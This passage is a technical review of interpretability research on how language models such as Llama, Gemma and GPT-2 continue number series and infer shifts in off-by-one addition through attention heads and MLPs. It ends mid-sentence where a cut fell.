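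The result also doesn't show where the model subtracts, because two different calculations would give 92. If position 27 holds the step, the subtraction happens there before retrieval, and later layers compute 100 + (−8). If position 27 holds 417 and 409 separately, later layers could compute 100 − 417 + 409, with the subtraction happening at the final comma after retrieval.

### Adding a constant offset instead

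The series also have a regularity that doesn't involve neighbouring numbers, because Chowdhury and colleagues made them by repeating a list of random numbers with an offset. In the example, each number in the second half is 33 higher than its counterpart in the first: 436 corresponds to 403, 444 to 411 and 450 to 417. The model could find the missing number's counterpart, 409, and add 33.

On an intact series this always gives the same answer as adding the step, because the two calculations only group the same three numbers differently:

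450 + (409 − 417) = 409 + (450 − 417) = 442

The left side subtracts neighbouring numbers, while the right side subtracts numbers that are 32 tokens apart. A model that computed the right side would not need a differencing circuit as defined here.

The offset algorithm is plausible because language models can probably do both of its parts. One is to find the earlier stretch that matches the current one and copy what followed. *Context parroting* (2025) reports that this strategy alone outperforms leading forecasting models on chaotic systems, and suggests that several induction heads together could carry it out. In the example, this strategy would give 409.

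The other part is to infer a constant and add it. In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-instruct five pairs of numbers that differed by the same amount, such as 12→19 and 40→47, followed by a new number. The model added the right constant in 87% of cases.

Interventions can separate the two algorithms even though intact series can't:

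| Condition | Adding the step | Adding the offset | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact series | 450 − 8 = 442 | 409 + 33 = 442 | 442 in the selected series |
| Position 27 patched into a run of 100s | 100 − 8 = 92 | 409 + 0 = 409 | Probability of 92 rose |
| Attention redirected from position 27 to 25 | 450 + 6 = 456 | 417 + 33 = 450 | Probability of 456 rose, but 442 stayed ahead |
| Position 27 taken from a series with 412, 409 | 450 − 3 = 447 | 409 + 33 = 442 | Not tested |

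In the run of 100s, all the numbers outside position 27 are equal, so any offset computed from them is zero and the offset algorithm would predict 409. The rise of 92 therefore shows that the offset algorithm is not the only one available to the model, at least if the offset comes from comparing other positions. The final comma could still receive both 417 and 409 from position 27, with all the arithmetic done at the comma. The model could first compute 100 − 417, an offset of −317, and then add 409.

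Patching one position at a time also biases the experiment against the offset algorithm. A model might estimate the offset from many pairs, such as 403 and 436 or 405 and 438, and patching a single position restores none of them. The experiment therefore could not detect the offset algorithm even if the model normally relied on it. It shows that the model can add the step, but not that doing so accounts for most of its answer on an intact series. It would help to know whether the probability of 409 also rose, since the model could use both algorithms at once.

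The experiment in the third row, which redirects attention by swapping keys, avoids this disadvantage because it leaves the numbers intact, so all the information needed for the offset is still present. Yet the prediction shifts towards 456 and not only towards 450. This is the best evidence against the offset algorithm in a normal run. Measuring 450 as well would strengthen it, because a general loss of confidence could also move some probability to 456.

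The fourth row would be a cleaner test because it keeps the number at position 27 the same and changes only the step that led to it. A complementary test would use a series containing 517, 509, which keeps the step at −8 but raises the number by 100. Adding the step would still give 442, while adding the offset would give 542.

### Finding the step to copy

Even if the model does add the retrieved step, it still has to find position 27, and doing so by matching the last step takes at least three rounds of attention. First, a head must bring 411 to position 25, where the model can compute +6. Second, another head must carry this +6 to position 27, marking it as the position after a step of +6. Third, a head at the final comma must attend to the marked position. The final comma must also receive the last step, +6, from position 57. There are enough layers for this, since the step is readable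 after layer 7 and the effect of patching starts around layer 14. But Chowdhury and colleagues did not test whether position 27 carries the preceding step, +6, as well as its own step, −8.

The researchers measured which positions matter to the heads at the final comma. They patched the output of one head at a time from the intact series into the run of 100s and recorded how much this raised the probability of the target, 92 in the example. They then divided that effect among the positions according to how strongly the head read from each one, measured as the attention weight times the length of the value vector. The five positions with the highest scores were 57, 33, 27, 55 and 25.

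Most of this list fits step matching. Positions 55 and 57 hold the two numbers that give the last step, position 25 holds the earlier +6, and position 27 holds the step to add. But positions 27, 25 and 57 also fit the offset algorithm, which needs the numbers they hold (409, 417 and 450). The score can also credit a position that doesn't help the prediction. If a useful head reads −8 from position 27 and also attends to position 57, both positions' scores rise. This may be why position 57 is on the list, since information about 450 should not help the model predict 92.

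Position 33, where the second half begins, is harder to explain, because matching one +6 to another does not require locating the start of the repetition. Chowdhury and colleagues think the model may detect the start of the pattern and use it to align the two halves. Position 33 is also the first place where the model could compute the offset, 436 − 403. In the example, it follows the largest jump in the series, and the size of that jump might itself attract attention.

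The key swap was meant to test whether attention finds position 27 by its step or by its place in the series. The team exchanged the keys of positions 25 and 27 from a given layer on, but left the value vectors, which carry the content a head reads, in place. Attention that would have gone to position 27 then goes to position 25, where the step is +6. The probability of 456 (450 + 6) rose and that of 442 fell, but 442 remained more likely.

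Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the model gives priority to the step itself, and that the value at position 27 must contain the information that its step follows the last one observed. The experiment doesn't establish either point. Because Llama uses rotary position embeddings, a swapped key carries both its position and any information about the preceding step, so swapping cannot separate the two. Simpler explanations might also account for 442 staying ahead. The comma after 409 could hold a copy of the step, or heads below the swapped layers could already have read it.

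Llama could find the required step in these series from position alone, because the repetition always starts at the seventeenth number. The required step is therefore always at position 27, 31 tokens before the final comma. Llama was not trained on this task, so it is unlikely to have a head that always attends 31 tokens back. But by the end of the prompt, 12 steps have recurred at the same distance, and the model could continue at that distance without matching the latest step.

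Bao and colleagues found a sign that models track position within a repeating cycle. When Llama-3.2-3B was given a series that alternated between two numbers, the hidden states at the commas fell into two groups that matched the alternation. All the commas are the same token, so the difference must come from the context. Information about position in the cycle can therefore be present at a comma, which is where retrieval happens in Chowdhury and colleagues' series, but this result doesn't show that the model uses that information to retrieve anything.

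Inserting one extra number near the end of the second half would distinguish the two ways of finding the step, because later steps would recur 34 tokens after their first occurrence instead of 32. Matching +6 would still lead to the correct place, but looking back the usual distance would lead to the step after −8.

### Which components subtract and add

The study does not identify any head or MLP as computing the step. The team patched each head at the final comma individually, but used the results only to score positions. Those heads could retrieve a step, but they cannot have computed the one at position 27, because that position comes before the final comma. Finding the subtraction would require examining the heads and MLPs at position 27. If the probes detect a step rather than a pair of numbers, the subtraction should happen by about layer 7.

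More is known about how the same model adds. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1-8B on plain sums and on questions such as which month comes six months after August. They searched for small subspaces of the hidden state whose contents, when swapped between prompts, would change the answer predictably. The amount to add reaches the last token at layer 15, and the MLP in layer 18 combines it with the starting value. For the question about August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February.

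Most of that MLP's contribution to the sum comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons represent the sum as a set of angles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For example, the period-10 angle gives the last digit.

The layers fit those in Chowdhury and colleagues' study well. A step retrieved from position 27 around layer 15 would arrive in time for these neurons to add it to 450. Such a code needs no separate mechanism for adding a negative step, since turning back by 8 on a circle of 10 is the same as turning forward by 2. The longer periods distinguish 442 from 452, but none can distinguish 442 from 342, so the model would need another way to get the hundreds digit right.

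Nobody has tested this connection. Feucht and colleagues left out backward questions, such as which month is four months before July, and questions about the distance between two dates. An easy first experiment would be to zero the 28 neurons while the model continues Chowdhury and colleagues' series. These neurons are very unlikely to compute the −8 at position 27, because the step is readable there about ten layers before them.

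In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that circles around as it advances, and that this helix plays a causal role in both addition and subtraction. This makes a learned subtraction at position 27 more plausible, but solving an explicit subtraction problem is a different task from computing the steps of a series without being asked to.

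The closest independent evidence for such unprompted subtraction comes from Hu and colleagues' number pairs. In a pair such as 12→19, only an arrow separates the two numbers, just as a comma separates neighbours in a series. Three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, carry most of the information about the constant to the end of the prompt. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when their outputs were replaced with an average, but usually barely changed when the same was done to random sets of three other important heads.

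These heads read mainly from the second number in each pair. In a prompt where the five pairs had different constants, the information the leading head read at each second number matched the difference within that pair. So the model had already related each number to the one before it, even though no single rule fitted all the pairs.

This result is harder to explain by copying than a linear probe's success at reading a plain difference would be. The heads encode the constant partly through waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which track its last digit. A linear readout cannot recover these waves from two numbers stored side by side, just as it cannot recover the remainders in Merin's copy-ceiling test. If the readout at each pair includes these waves, some nonlinear component must have combined the two numbers earlier. But the match at individual pairs comes from a plot of one random prompt,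 and Hu and colleagues did not trace which components produce the difference.

### Other models

Chowdhury and colleagues tested only one model. Bao and colleagues later studied number series in several, including Llama 3.1-8B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. They cite the finding about first differences but did not retest it. In their periodic series the numbers themselves repeat, so an ordinary induction head could continue them without computing any steps. Their measures describe how attention and hidden states are organised overall, and they say these measures do not establish a causal mechanism.

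Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis on other models. The results were consistent in two smaller Llama models and similar in direction in Qwen-2.5-7B, which comes from a different developer. This suggests that other models also infer a constant difference from pairs, but the analysis did not test whether they store the steps of a longer series or match them to find the next one.

Unlike Llama 3.1-8B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma 4 give each digit its own token. To subtract 409 from 417, such a model would have to either combine each number's digits first or subtract digit by digit and handle the borrowing. Running the same series on one of these models would show whether induction over steps depends on having each number in one token.

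## Off-by-one addition and the gap between expected and shown answers

In the series that Chowdhury and colleagues studied, the prompt contains both numbers needed for a step, but in off-by-one addition it contains only one. In the prompt 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=, each shown answer is one more than the true sum, so the answer that fits the pattern is 7. The model has to compute the true sums itself before it can find the shift. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) traces how language models do this.

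A language model predicts the next token at every position, so the natural place for it to compute the true sum of 1+1 is the "=" sign. The shown answer, 3, is the next token. A circuit that subtracted the expected answer from the shown one would therefore compare adjacent positions, although the expected answer would be the model's own prediction.

### How well models do the task

Ye and colleagues tested Llama-2 (7B), Llama-3 (8B), Mistral-v0.1 (7B), Gemma-2 (9B), Qwen-2.5 (7B) and Phi-4 (14B) with up to 32 examples per prompt and numbers from 0 to 999. The correct answer never appeared among the examples, so the models could not get it by copying. All six models improved with more examples, and Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight. When the team allowed the correct answer to appear among the examples, Mistral and Gemma-2 did better on the problems where it did, so these two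 probably also copy answers when possible.

Most of the analysis concerns Google's Gemma-2 on numbers from 0 to 9. The model gave the shifted answer 86% of the time with 16 examples, but only 33% with four. To save computation, the team searched for the circuit with four examples and ran most later tests with 16. The model therefore usually failed on the prompts used in the search, but the search could still find heads that favour the shifted answer, even where their effect was too small to change the model's output.

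### Tracing the shift backwards

The search used path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one connection at a time. It compares an ordinary prompt (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) with the off-by-one prompt. The researcher takes one head's output from the ordinary run and puts it into the off-by-one run, but lets it affect only one chosen target, such as the final output or the input of a later head. If L is the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7, the effect is

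r = (L_patched − L_off-by-one) / (L_off-by-one − L_ordinary)

A value of −100% means the patch fully restores ordinary addition, and 0% means it changes nothing. Suppose 6 leads 7 by 5 logits in the ordinary run and the two are tied in the off-by-one run. The strongest head that Ye and colleagues highlight in Gemma-2, head 7 in layer 39 (39.7 for short), has r = −27%, so patching it would give 6 a lead of 1.35 logits.

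Ten heads had a direct effect of more than 2% on the output. The team sorted them into two groups by where they attend, then found a third group by patching into the value inputs of one of the first two.

| Group | Attention | Gemma-2 (42 layers) | Llama-3 (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From a shown answer to the "=" before it | 29.5, 31.4, 31.5, 35.9, 35.14, 38.6, 38.7, 38.9 | 21.7, 22.25, 22.27, 24.10, 24.11 |
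| Function induction heads | From the last "=" to earlier shown answers | 25.13, 32.1, 32.6, 36.7, 39.7, 39.12 | 23.13, 23.15, 26.2 |
| Consolidation heads | To the current token and the start-of-text token | 40.11, 40.12, 41.4, 41.5 | 28.16, 28.17, 28.18, 29.10, 29.11, 30.25, 31.1 |

Ye and colleagues propose that the groups work together as follows:

1. At the "=" of 1+1=, earlier layers prepare the answer 2.
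2. At the shown answer, 3, the previous-token heads look back at the "=" and register that the answer is not the expected one.
3. At the last "=", the function induction heads collect this information from the earlier answers and write "+1".
4. In the last layers, the consolidation heads weigh 6 against 7.

The mechanism is called function induction, after the induction heads described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The model retrieves a function, f(x) = x + 1, and applies it to a new number, whereas an induction head copies a token.

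In Gemma-2, function induction head 25.13 is in an earlier layer than all eight previous-token heads, so it cannot read their output and must get its information another way. The consolidation heads together promote the ordinary sum, which works against the shift. Ye and colleagues say that they do not fully understand this group.

The 18 heads in Gemma-2 recover 78.4% of the model's preference for the shifted answer when the other heads are knocked out. Adding six more raises this to 89%. Two of the six fit none of the groups. One of them, head 40.0, attends from "=" to itself in ordinary addition but not in off-by-one addition. This change may weaken the ordinary answer.

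### Do the previous-token heads carry the expected answer?

The attention pattern fits a comparison of neighbours, and the previous-token heads matter to the result. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of all eight previous-token heads with those from the ordinary run, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 4%. When they replaced eight random heads instead, accuracy was 89%.

But the experiments do not establish that these heads carry the expected answer. Path patching can hardly detect this with these prompts, because the true sums are the same in both. The text up to the first "=" is also the same, so the model's state there is identical in the two runs. A head that read only from that "=" in both runs would write the same vector each time, and swapping the vectors would have no effect.

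The measured effect must come from something that differs between the runs. One candidate is the strength of attention. The shown answer sets the head's query, so the head could attend more or less to the "=" depending on whether the prediction there matches that answer. This would resemble the rotated-curve design, which compares through attention scores. Another candidate is the state at later "=" signs. After 1+1=3, the model may already give 5 a higher probability at 2+2=, so the heads could be passing on a shift that the model had inferred earlier.

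A second experiment gives better evidence of what the previous-token heads write. The team averaged each head's output at the shown answers in off-by-one prompts, then added the averages at the second 2 in prompts such as "2=2, 3=". Averaging over different sums should blur any particular expected answer and keep the shift, which the examples share. Together, the added averages made 4 more likely after "3=", as a "+1" signal should.

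They also made 2 more likely, which Ye and colleagues did not expect and attribute to the averaging and to the difference between the two tasks. Ordinary copying might also explain it, since 2 is the answer shown in that prompt. Head 35.14 promotes x + 1 and suppresses x − 1, while head 38.7 promotes numbers one or two away in both directions. So these heads probably write something about the shift, but it is less clear that they all encode its direction.

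We also don't know where the subtraction happens, if it happens at all. A head could bring the expected answer to the shown answer's position, where an MLP could subtract it, but Ye and colleagues leave the role of the MLPs to future work. In slides also titled *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Ren and Jia (2026) label the whole step-by-step account "Our hypothesis".

Changing the expected answers while keeping the shown ones would directly test whether the circuit subtracts. At 4+3=8, for example, a researcher could give the previous-token heads the "=" state from an ordinary 3+2=, where the expected answer is 5 instead of 7. The gap between the expected and shown answers would then be 3 instead of 1. If every example were changed this way, each with a sum two smaller than the original, a circuit that subtracts should continue 3+3= with 9.

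### How several heads add up to "+1"

To see what each function induction head contributes, Ye and colleagues added its output to prompts such as 2=2, 3=. The model would normally answer 3, so a full "+1" signal should make it answer 4. They also tested three weaker heads, and measured how much the logit of every digit changed for every input.

Each head contributes only part of the "+1" effect. Head 39.7 promotes x + 1, head 32.1 promotes all digits greater than x, head 24.9 suppresses x, and head 28.6 suppresses x − 1. The example below applies these four effects to x = 3, with invented effect sizes.

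| | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits before | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 39.7 promotes x + 1 | | | +2 | |
| 32.1 promotes digits above x | | | +1 | +1 |
| 24.9 suppresses x | | −2 | | |
| 28.6 suppresses x − 1 | −1 | | | |
| Logits after | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

With these numbers, no single head would rank 4 first, though head 39.7 would tie it with 3. Together, the heads put 4 clearly ahead. In Gemma-2, the combined effect of all nine heads was also close to f(x) = x + 1 across the digits.

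Replacing the outputs of the six main function induction heads with those from ordinary addition reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

The same heads are active in ordinary addition, where together they promote the correct sum x and suppress x − 1. Putting their outputs from ordinary addition into the off-by-one run therefore removes a push towards 7 and also adds one towards 6. Replacing the heads' outputs with an average over many different shifts would give a fairer estimate of how much the behaviour depends on them.

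### The same groups in other models

Path patching identified all three groups in Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral, although Mistral's two consolidation heads had weaker and less consistent effects. Replacing the function induction heads' outputs restored ordinary addition in each of these models too.

The heads' individual contributions differ between models. Of Llama-3's three function induction heads, one promotes x + 1 and sometimes x + 2, while the other two promote both x − 1 and x + 1. In Llama-2, the heads' combined effect is closer to x + 2 than to x + 1, which may explain why the model gave the right answer only 6% of the time on numbers from 0 to 9. The models are therefore more alike in the attention patterns and overall role of their heads than in what each head writes.

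A transformer trained on shifted sums may not learn to infer the shift. Ye and colleagues trained a three-layer model from scratch on prompts with five examples each. When half the prompts used ordinary addition and half used a shift of 1, the model scored 53.7% on ordinary addition and 42.3% on the shifted sums, so it could not identify the task from the examples. When half used a shift of 0 and half a shift of 2, it scored 75.7% on a shift of 1, which was not in its training data, and at most 16% on either shift it had trained on. It seems to have averaged its training tasks instead of inferring the shift from the prompt.

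### Reuse in other tasks

Ye and colleagues then tested whether Gemma-2's function induction heads also matter in four related tasks. For each task, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from the ordinary version of the task.

| Task | Ordinary example | Shifted example |
|---|---|---|
| Off-by-two addition | 4+3=7 | 4+3=9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Answer: B | Answer: C |
| Caesar cipher | c → c | c → e |
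| Base-8 addition | 25+16=41 | 25+16=43 |

Performance on the shifted version fell substantially in all four tasks, and the model gave the ordinary answers more often. With six heads replaced, it still gave the shifted answer on 12% of the multiple-choice questions and 36% of the cipher problems. Also replacing the three weaker heads reduced both rates to about zero. These three heads may matter more for letters than for numbers.

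Base-8 addition also involves a shift, though less obviously. If the last digits add up to less than 8, as in 60+16=76, the base-8 answer is the same as the ordinary one. If they add up to 8 or more, the base-8 answer, read as an ordinary number, is greater by 2. A model can therefore get the right answer by adding normally and then adding 2 when needed.

Gemma-2 mostly failed to learn when to add 2. Ye and colleagues tested it on three cases, using 100 prompts per case with 32 examples in each prompt. When no digits needed to change, it changed them in 7% of answers. When both digits had to change, as from 48 to 50, it changed both in only 16%. When only the last digit had to change, as from 41 to 43, it changed only that digit in 14%. After the function induction heads' outputs were replaced, it changed no digits in any of the 300 answers.

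These results are consistent with heads that combine the shifts shown in the examples and apply the result to the new sum. When the examples mix shifts of 0 and 2, the model must also determine which shift applies to the new sum.

### A difference or a familiar shift?

Off-by-one addition is a weak test of whether the model subtracts, as is a series that counts up by one, because the model might only recognise that each shown answer is the successor of the expected one. This would also explain why the same heads work on letters, since B follows A as 4 follows 3. Larger shifts make this explanation easier to test.

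Ye and colleagues tried every shift from −10 to +10 on larger numbers. Gemma-2 and Llama-3 both did worse as the shift grew, but Gemma-2 did well again at +10 and −10. Gemma-2 gives each digit its own token, so adding 10 usually means adding 1 to the tens digit, which a circuit for small shifts could handle. Gemma-2 also did better with even shifts than with odd ones. Both irregularities would be surprising if the model simply measured the size of the gap.

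The cipher results are consistent with this. Gemma-2 performed reasonably well at shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13, and poorly at the others. A shift of 3 is traditionally credited to Julius Caesar, and 13 is the widely used ROT13 cipher. Counting 13 letters should be no easier than counting 4, but the model has probably seen many more examples of ROT13.

Individual heads also seem to specialise. Head 25.13 mainly writes shifts of +2 and −2, and contributes to shifts of +1 and −1 only by suppressing x. Heads 32.1 and 24.9 suppress x whatever the shift. On this evidence, Gemma-2 seems more likely to select from a few familiar shifts than to compute a general difference. Its poor answers do not rule out that it computes one, though, because it might measure a shift of 7 letters correctly and then fail to count 7 letters forward.

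Llama-3 is a better candidate than Gemma-2 for a general mechanism. It handled most shifts better, and Hu and colleagues found that its instruction-tuned version represents shifts from 1 to 30 in a shared code when given number pairs such as 12→19. In each of the three main heads, six dimensions capture 97% of the variation between shifts. Four of them track the last digit of the shift, and the other two track its rough size. If the model stored each familiar shift separately, we would not expect such a regular code.

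Hu and colleagues selected important heads using 25 of the shifts and tested them on the other five. The heads' outputs produced the right answer 87% of the time on these five, compared with 83% on the original 25, so the same heads also carry shifts that were not used to select them. The test does not show that the heads can combine known shifts into a new one, because the outputs for each of the five shifts came from prompts that used that shift.

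Off-by-one addition may not use this code. Hu and colleagues' heads are in layers 13 and 15, while the function induction heads in Llama-3 are in layers 23 and 26. The later position makes sense if the model must compute the ordinary sum first. Feucht and colleagues located much of that computation in layer 18 of the closely related Llama 3.1-8B. In Hu and colleagues' pairs, both numbers are in the text, so the model can compute their difference earlier.

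Testing Llama-3 on off-by-k addition with shifts such as 17 and 23 would help tell the two explanations apart. If the model computes a difference, its accuracy should not depend on whether a shift is familiar, and the shifts in its wrong answers should be close to the correct shift or share its last digit. If it selects from familiar shifts, the shifts in its wrong answers should cluster at values such as 10 and 20.

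The final answers could still mislead, since applying a large shift may be harder than detecting it. A researcher could also copy the previous-token heads' outputs from examples with a shift of 17 into a prompt of ordinary sums. If those outputs encode a general difference, the model should add 17 even to sums that did not appear in the original examples.

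## Counting sequences such as "2 4 6" in GPT-2 and Llama-2

A model that continues "2 4 6" with 8 may have worked out that the step is 2 and added it to 6, or it may have learned the answer from the many texts that count in twos. The first studies of counting circuits, from 2023, mostly used series that go up by one, where a model can store what follows each item. Three years later, Chowdhury and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B sequences with irregular steps.

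### Heads that store the next item

Gould, Ho and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Head 9.1 was the only head that ranked the correct day above the other six in every prompt. Each prompt names only one day, so the head had no earlier item to compare it with.

The team then reduced the model to a few parts. They passed the named day through the first layer's MLP, sent the result directly to heads 9.1 and 10.3, and made both heads attend only to that day. Head 10.3 mainly copies the day. With the layer 9 MLP added at the end, this circuit answered all seven prompts correctly.

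*Successor Heads* (2023) turned the same path into a general test. For a single token t, it computes

scores = U · OV · MLP₀(E(t))

where E is the token embedding, MLP₀ is the first layer's MLP, OV belongs to the head being tested, and U converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If t is "Monday", the head passes when "Tuesday" scores highest among the days. A successor head is one that passes for more than half the tokens in a set that includes numbers up to 200, days and months. The paper found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

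The formula takes only one item as input, so the path it describes cannot subtract neighbouring items. The weights fix the step at one. Given only the 6, a successor head would write the same thing after "2 4 6" as after "4 5 6".

One head can handle several kinds of series because the model represents an item's position in a series partly separately from the kind of series. *Successor Heads* found linear maps that separate the two, so combining the position "second" with the kind "month" gives a vector that decodes as "February". The paper also found features that track a number's last digit, although these do not account for days or letters. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small shows a trace of this shared representation, since it sometimes outputs "third" when given "February", though it never outputs "March".

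More recent evidence for a shared code comes from Llama 3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the model's state that holds the sum in "6+8=" and copied it into questions about months. The model then answered "February", the month that corresponds to 14. Such swaps worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without them. Unlike a successor head, this mechanism takes the amount to add as an input. It could continue "2 4 6" if another component supplied the difference of 2, but the prompts in these experiments state the amount to add.

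### Shared circuits for digits, number words and months

A successor head still needs other components to identify the series and direct its attention to the last item. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for these components in GPT-2 small. Their prompts placed four items in order among other words, as in "Kyle born in February. Bob born in March." They made 1,536 prompts for each of digits, number words and months.

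To find the circuit for each task, they started with the whole model and tried removing one head or MLP at a time. They did this by replacing its output with its average on prompts with the items out of order, such as 8 1 4 instead of 1 2 3. They measured performance as the score of the next item minus the score of the last item shown. If performance stayed above 80% of the original, they left the component out. They swept backwards and forwards through the layers until they could remove nothing more.

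Heads 0.1, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 were important in all three circuits. Head 0.1 seems to detect repeated words in general. Lan and colleagues propose that head 4.4 recognises items in order, head 7.11 passes this information to the end of the prompt, and head 9.1 and the layer 9 MLP produce the next item.

Head 4.4 comes closest to comparing neighbours. In prompts with the months in order and the numbers shuffled, it attended from months to earlier months but not from numbers to earlier numbers, so its attention depends on how the items are related. The head may be checking only whether one item follows another, which would not give the size of a step.

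It is also unclear which component moves the prediction from the last item to the next. In 99.67% of the digit prompts, the model's top guess changed from the last number to the next one between the MLPs of layers 8 and 9. Lan and colleagues conclude that the layer 9 MLP is mostly responsible. But head 9.1 also adds its output between those two points, and in "8 9 10 11" the correct answer, 12, was already the second choice after layer 8, so lowering the score of 11 would have been enough to put 12 first. Gould and colleagues interpret the same MLP this way in their prompts about days, where it mainly lowers the score of the day already named. The measure used to find the circuits cannot distinguish raising the next item's score from lowering the last item's score, because both improve it equally.

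If this circuit computed the step between adjacent numbers, it should also handle a step of −1. Lan and colleagues also studied decreasing sequences and found that the circuits for these had more differences from the three main circuits than overlaps with them. This fits a model that stores each number's successor better than one that uses a general subtraction, although a model could also use one subtraction circuit followed by different components for counting up and down.

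### Removing the heads from Llama-2

In Llama-2-7B, the same search found three important heads shared by the tasks: 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17. Head 5.25 attends like GPT-2's head 4.4, and head 20.17 attends to the last item like GPT-2's head 9.1. Removing head 20.17 from the circuits reduced performance by 57% on digits, 40% on number words and 27% on months.

Lan and colleagues then tested whether the circuits matter for other steps and for arithmetic. They set the outputs of all the heads in a task's circuit to zero, which was about 80 to 90 of the model's 1,024 heads, and counted how many of 50 prompts the model got wrong. For comparison, they removed 50 random sets of 100 heads, excluding the 16 heads that all three circuits share.

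| Prompts | Wrong without random heads | Wrong without one task's heads (range over the three tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 | 3% | 96–100% |
| Steps of 2 | 8% | 96–100% |
| Steps of 3 | 28% | 100% |
| Steps of 10 | 4% | 96–100% |
| Steps of 100 | 8% | 100% |
| Adding two-digit numbers | 33% | 98–100% |
| Subtracting two-digit numbers | 20% | 92–96% |

These results are good evidence that the tasks depend on some of the same heads, but not that the heads compute a step, because any way of continuing a series needs the last number. If the removed heads carry the 6 in "2 4 6" to the end of the prompt, the model will fail whether it adds a step or looks up the answer. Arithmetic will fail for the same reason if these heads also carry the numbers in a sum. In "23+45", the prompt also includes the amount to add, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

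The damage is also just as severe for steps of 1. A model that had lost only its ability to compute steps should still be able to continue "4 5 6" with a successor head, and might answer 7 after "2 4 6". Answers of 7 can't be identified from the table, because 7 and a random word count as equally wrong.

Removing the month heads impaired even the model's ability to recite a fixed list. When asked for the months of the year, it listed February twice and jumped from May to August. With 86 random heads removed instead, it kept the months in order in 47 of 50 trials. Random heads are a weak control because Lan and colleagues selected the circuit heads for their importance, and most random heads matter little. A better control would remove heads that are equally important to an unrelated task.

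Removing only the three shared heads had much smaller effects. On questions such as which month comes nine months after August, the model got 37% of its previously correct answers wrong, compared with 13% when three random heads were removed. The model failed to continue a simple series such as "1 2 3" in most prompts only after about 40 to 80 heads were removed, so it probably has several ways to compute the answer.

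The larger steps may not require subtraction. Because Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, only one token changes at each step in "100 200 300", and it goes up by one. A successor head could turn the 3 into a 4, and the model could copy the zeros. Steps of 10 usually work the same way. The attention patterns fit this explanation, since the 3 in 300 attends to the 2 in 200.

Steps of 2 and 3 are better tests, but stored knowledge could still help because text contains many lists of even numbers and multiples of three. A successor head might also contribute without information about the step, because these heads promote items after the current one more than items before it. For an input of 78, the three tokens that GPT-2's head 9.1 promotes most are 79, 80 and 81. A second component that promoted even numbers would then be enough to select 80.

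Head 5.25 attends in much the same way in series with larger steps as in series that go up by one. When the step is not a multiple of ten, the last digit of each number attends to the last digit of an earlier one. The head could therefore supply one of the two inputs to a subtraction, but attention patterns don't show what it writes. Head 6.11 is another candidate, because it was especially important when Lan and colleagues ran their search on series such as "2 4 6". They describe their work on larger steps as preliminary.

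### Counting by one in later studies

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) used sparse autoencoder features to trace a circuit that continues numbered lists. Some features in layer 3 increment many numbers and letters. Others respond to repetitions of a particular token, such as "3". Together they feed features in layer 5 that are each specific to one number. The most active of these turns "3" into "4" in lists where the same words precede each number, as in "Chapter 1", "Chapter 2". This is close to a stored table of successors, with context determining when to use it.

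Successor heads do not seem to be equally important in every model. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which sends each token through 8 of 64 small expert networks in every layer. The test used 118 series of days, months, ordinals and numbers, all with steps of one, and each model continued 76–81% of them correctly. Xu then replaced the outputs of five heads in each model with averages, choosing the heads that best matched the attention pattern of a successor head, which attends to the current item.

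| Model | Drop without the five heads | Average drop without random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 points | 21 points |
| OLMo 1B | 81 points | 57.5 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2 points | 21 points |

The large drop in OLMo is hard to interpret because all five heads are in layer 0, where removing almost any five heads does serious damage. In Pythia, the top head puts 91% of its attention on the previous token and 7% on the current one, which is not typical of a successor head.

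Previous-token heads mattered most in OLMoE, where accuracy fell by 58 points without them, compared with 28 points in Pythia. So a model can depend on the previous item even when the step is always one. The heads might compare the two items, or they might only help the model identify the text as a list of days. The same heads in OLMoE matter for recalling which person lives in which city, a task with no steps, so they probably have a more general role.

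### Same last number, different steps

A better test would keep the last number fixed and change the step. A successor head that reads only the last number would then give the same answer every time:

| Series | Step | Stored successor of 41 | Adding the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 40 41 | +1 | 42 | 42 |
| 37 39 41 | +2 | 42 | 43 |
| 35 38 41 | +3 | 42 | 44 |
| 27 34 41 | +7 | 42 | 48 |

The test also works for Llama-2 because all the answers begin with 4, so a researcher can supply the 4 and compare the model's scores for the second digit. Repeating Lan and colleagues' ablations on these series would also help show which abilities the ablations damage. If the ablated model answered 42 every time, it would have lost the ability to use the step size but kept the ability to add one. If its answers were scattered, the damage would be more general.

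Correct answers to all four series would rule out a lookup based on the last number alone. They would not rule out a lookup based on the last two numbers, with 48 stored as the continuation of "34 41". Nor would they show where the model computes the step. For that, a researcher could run "35 38 41", where the answer is 44, and replace one component's output at the last number with its output from another series. The new answer would depend on what the component carries:

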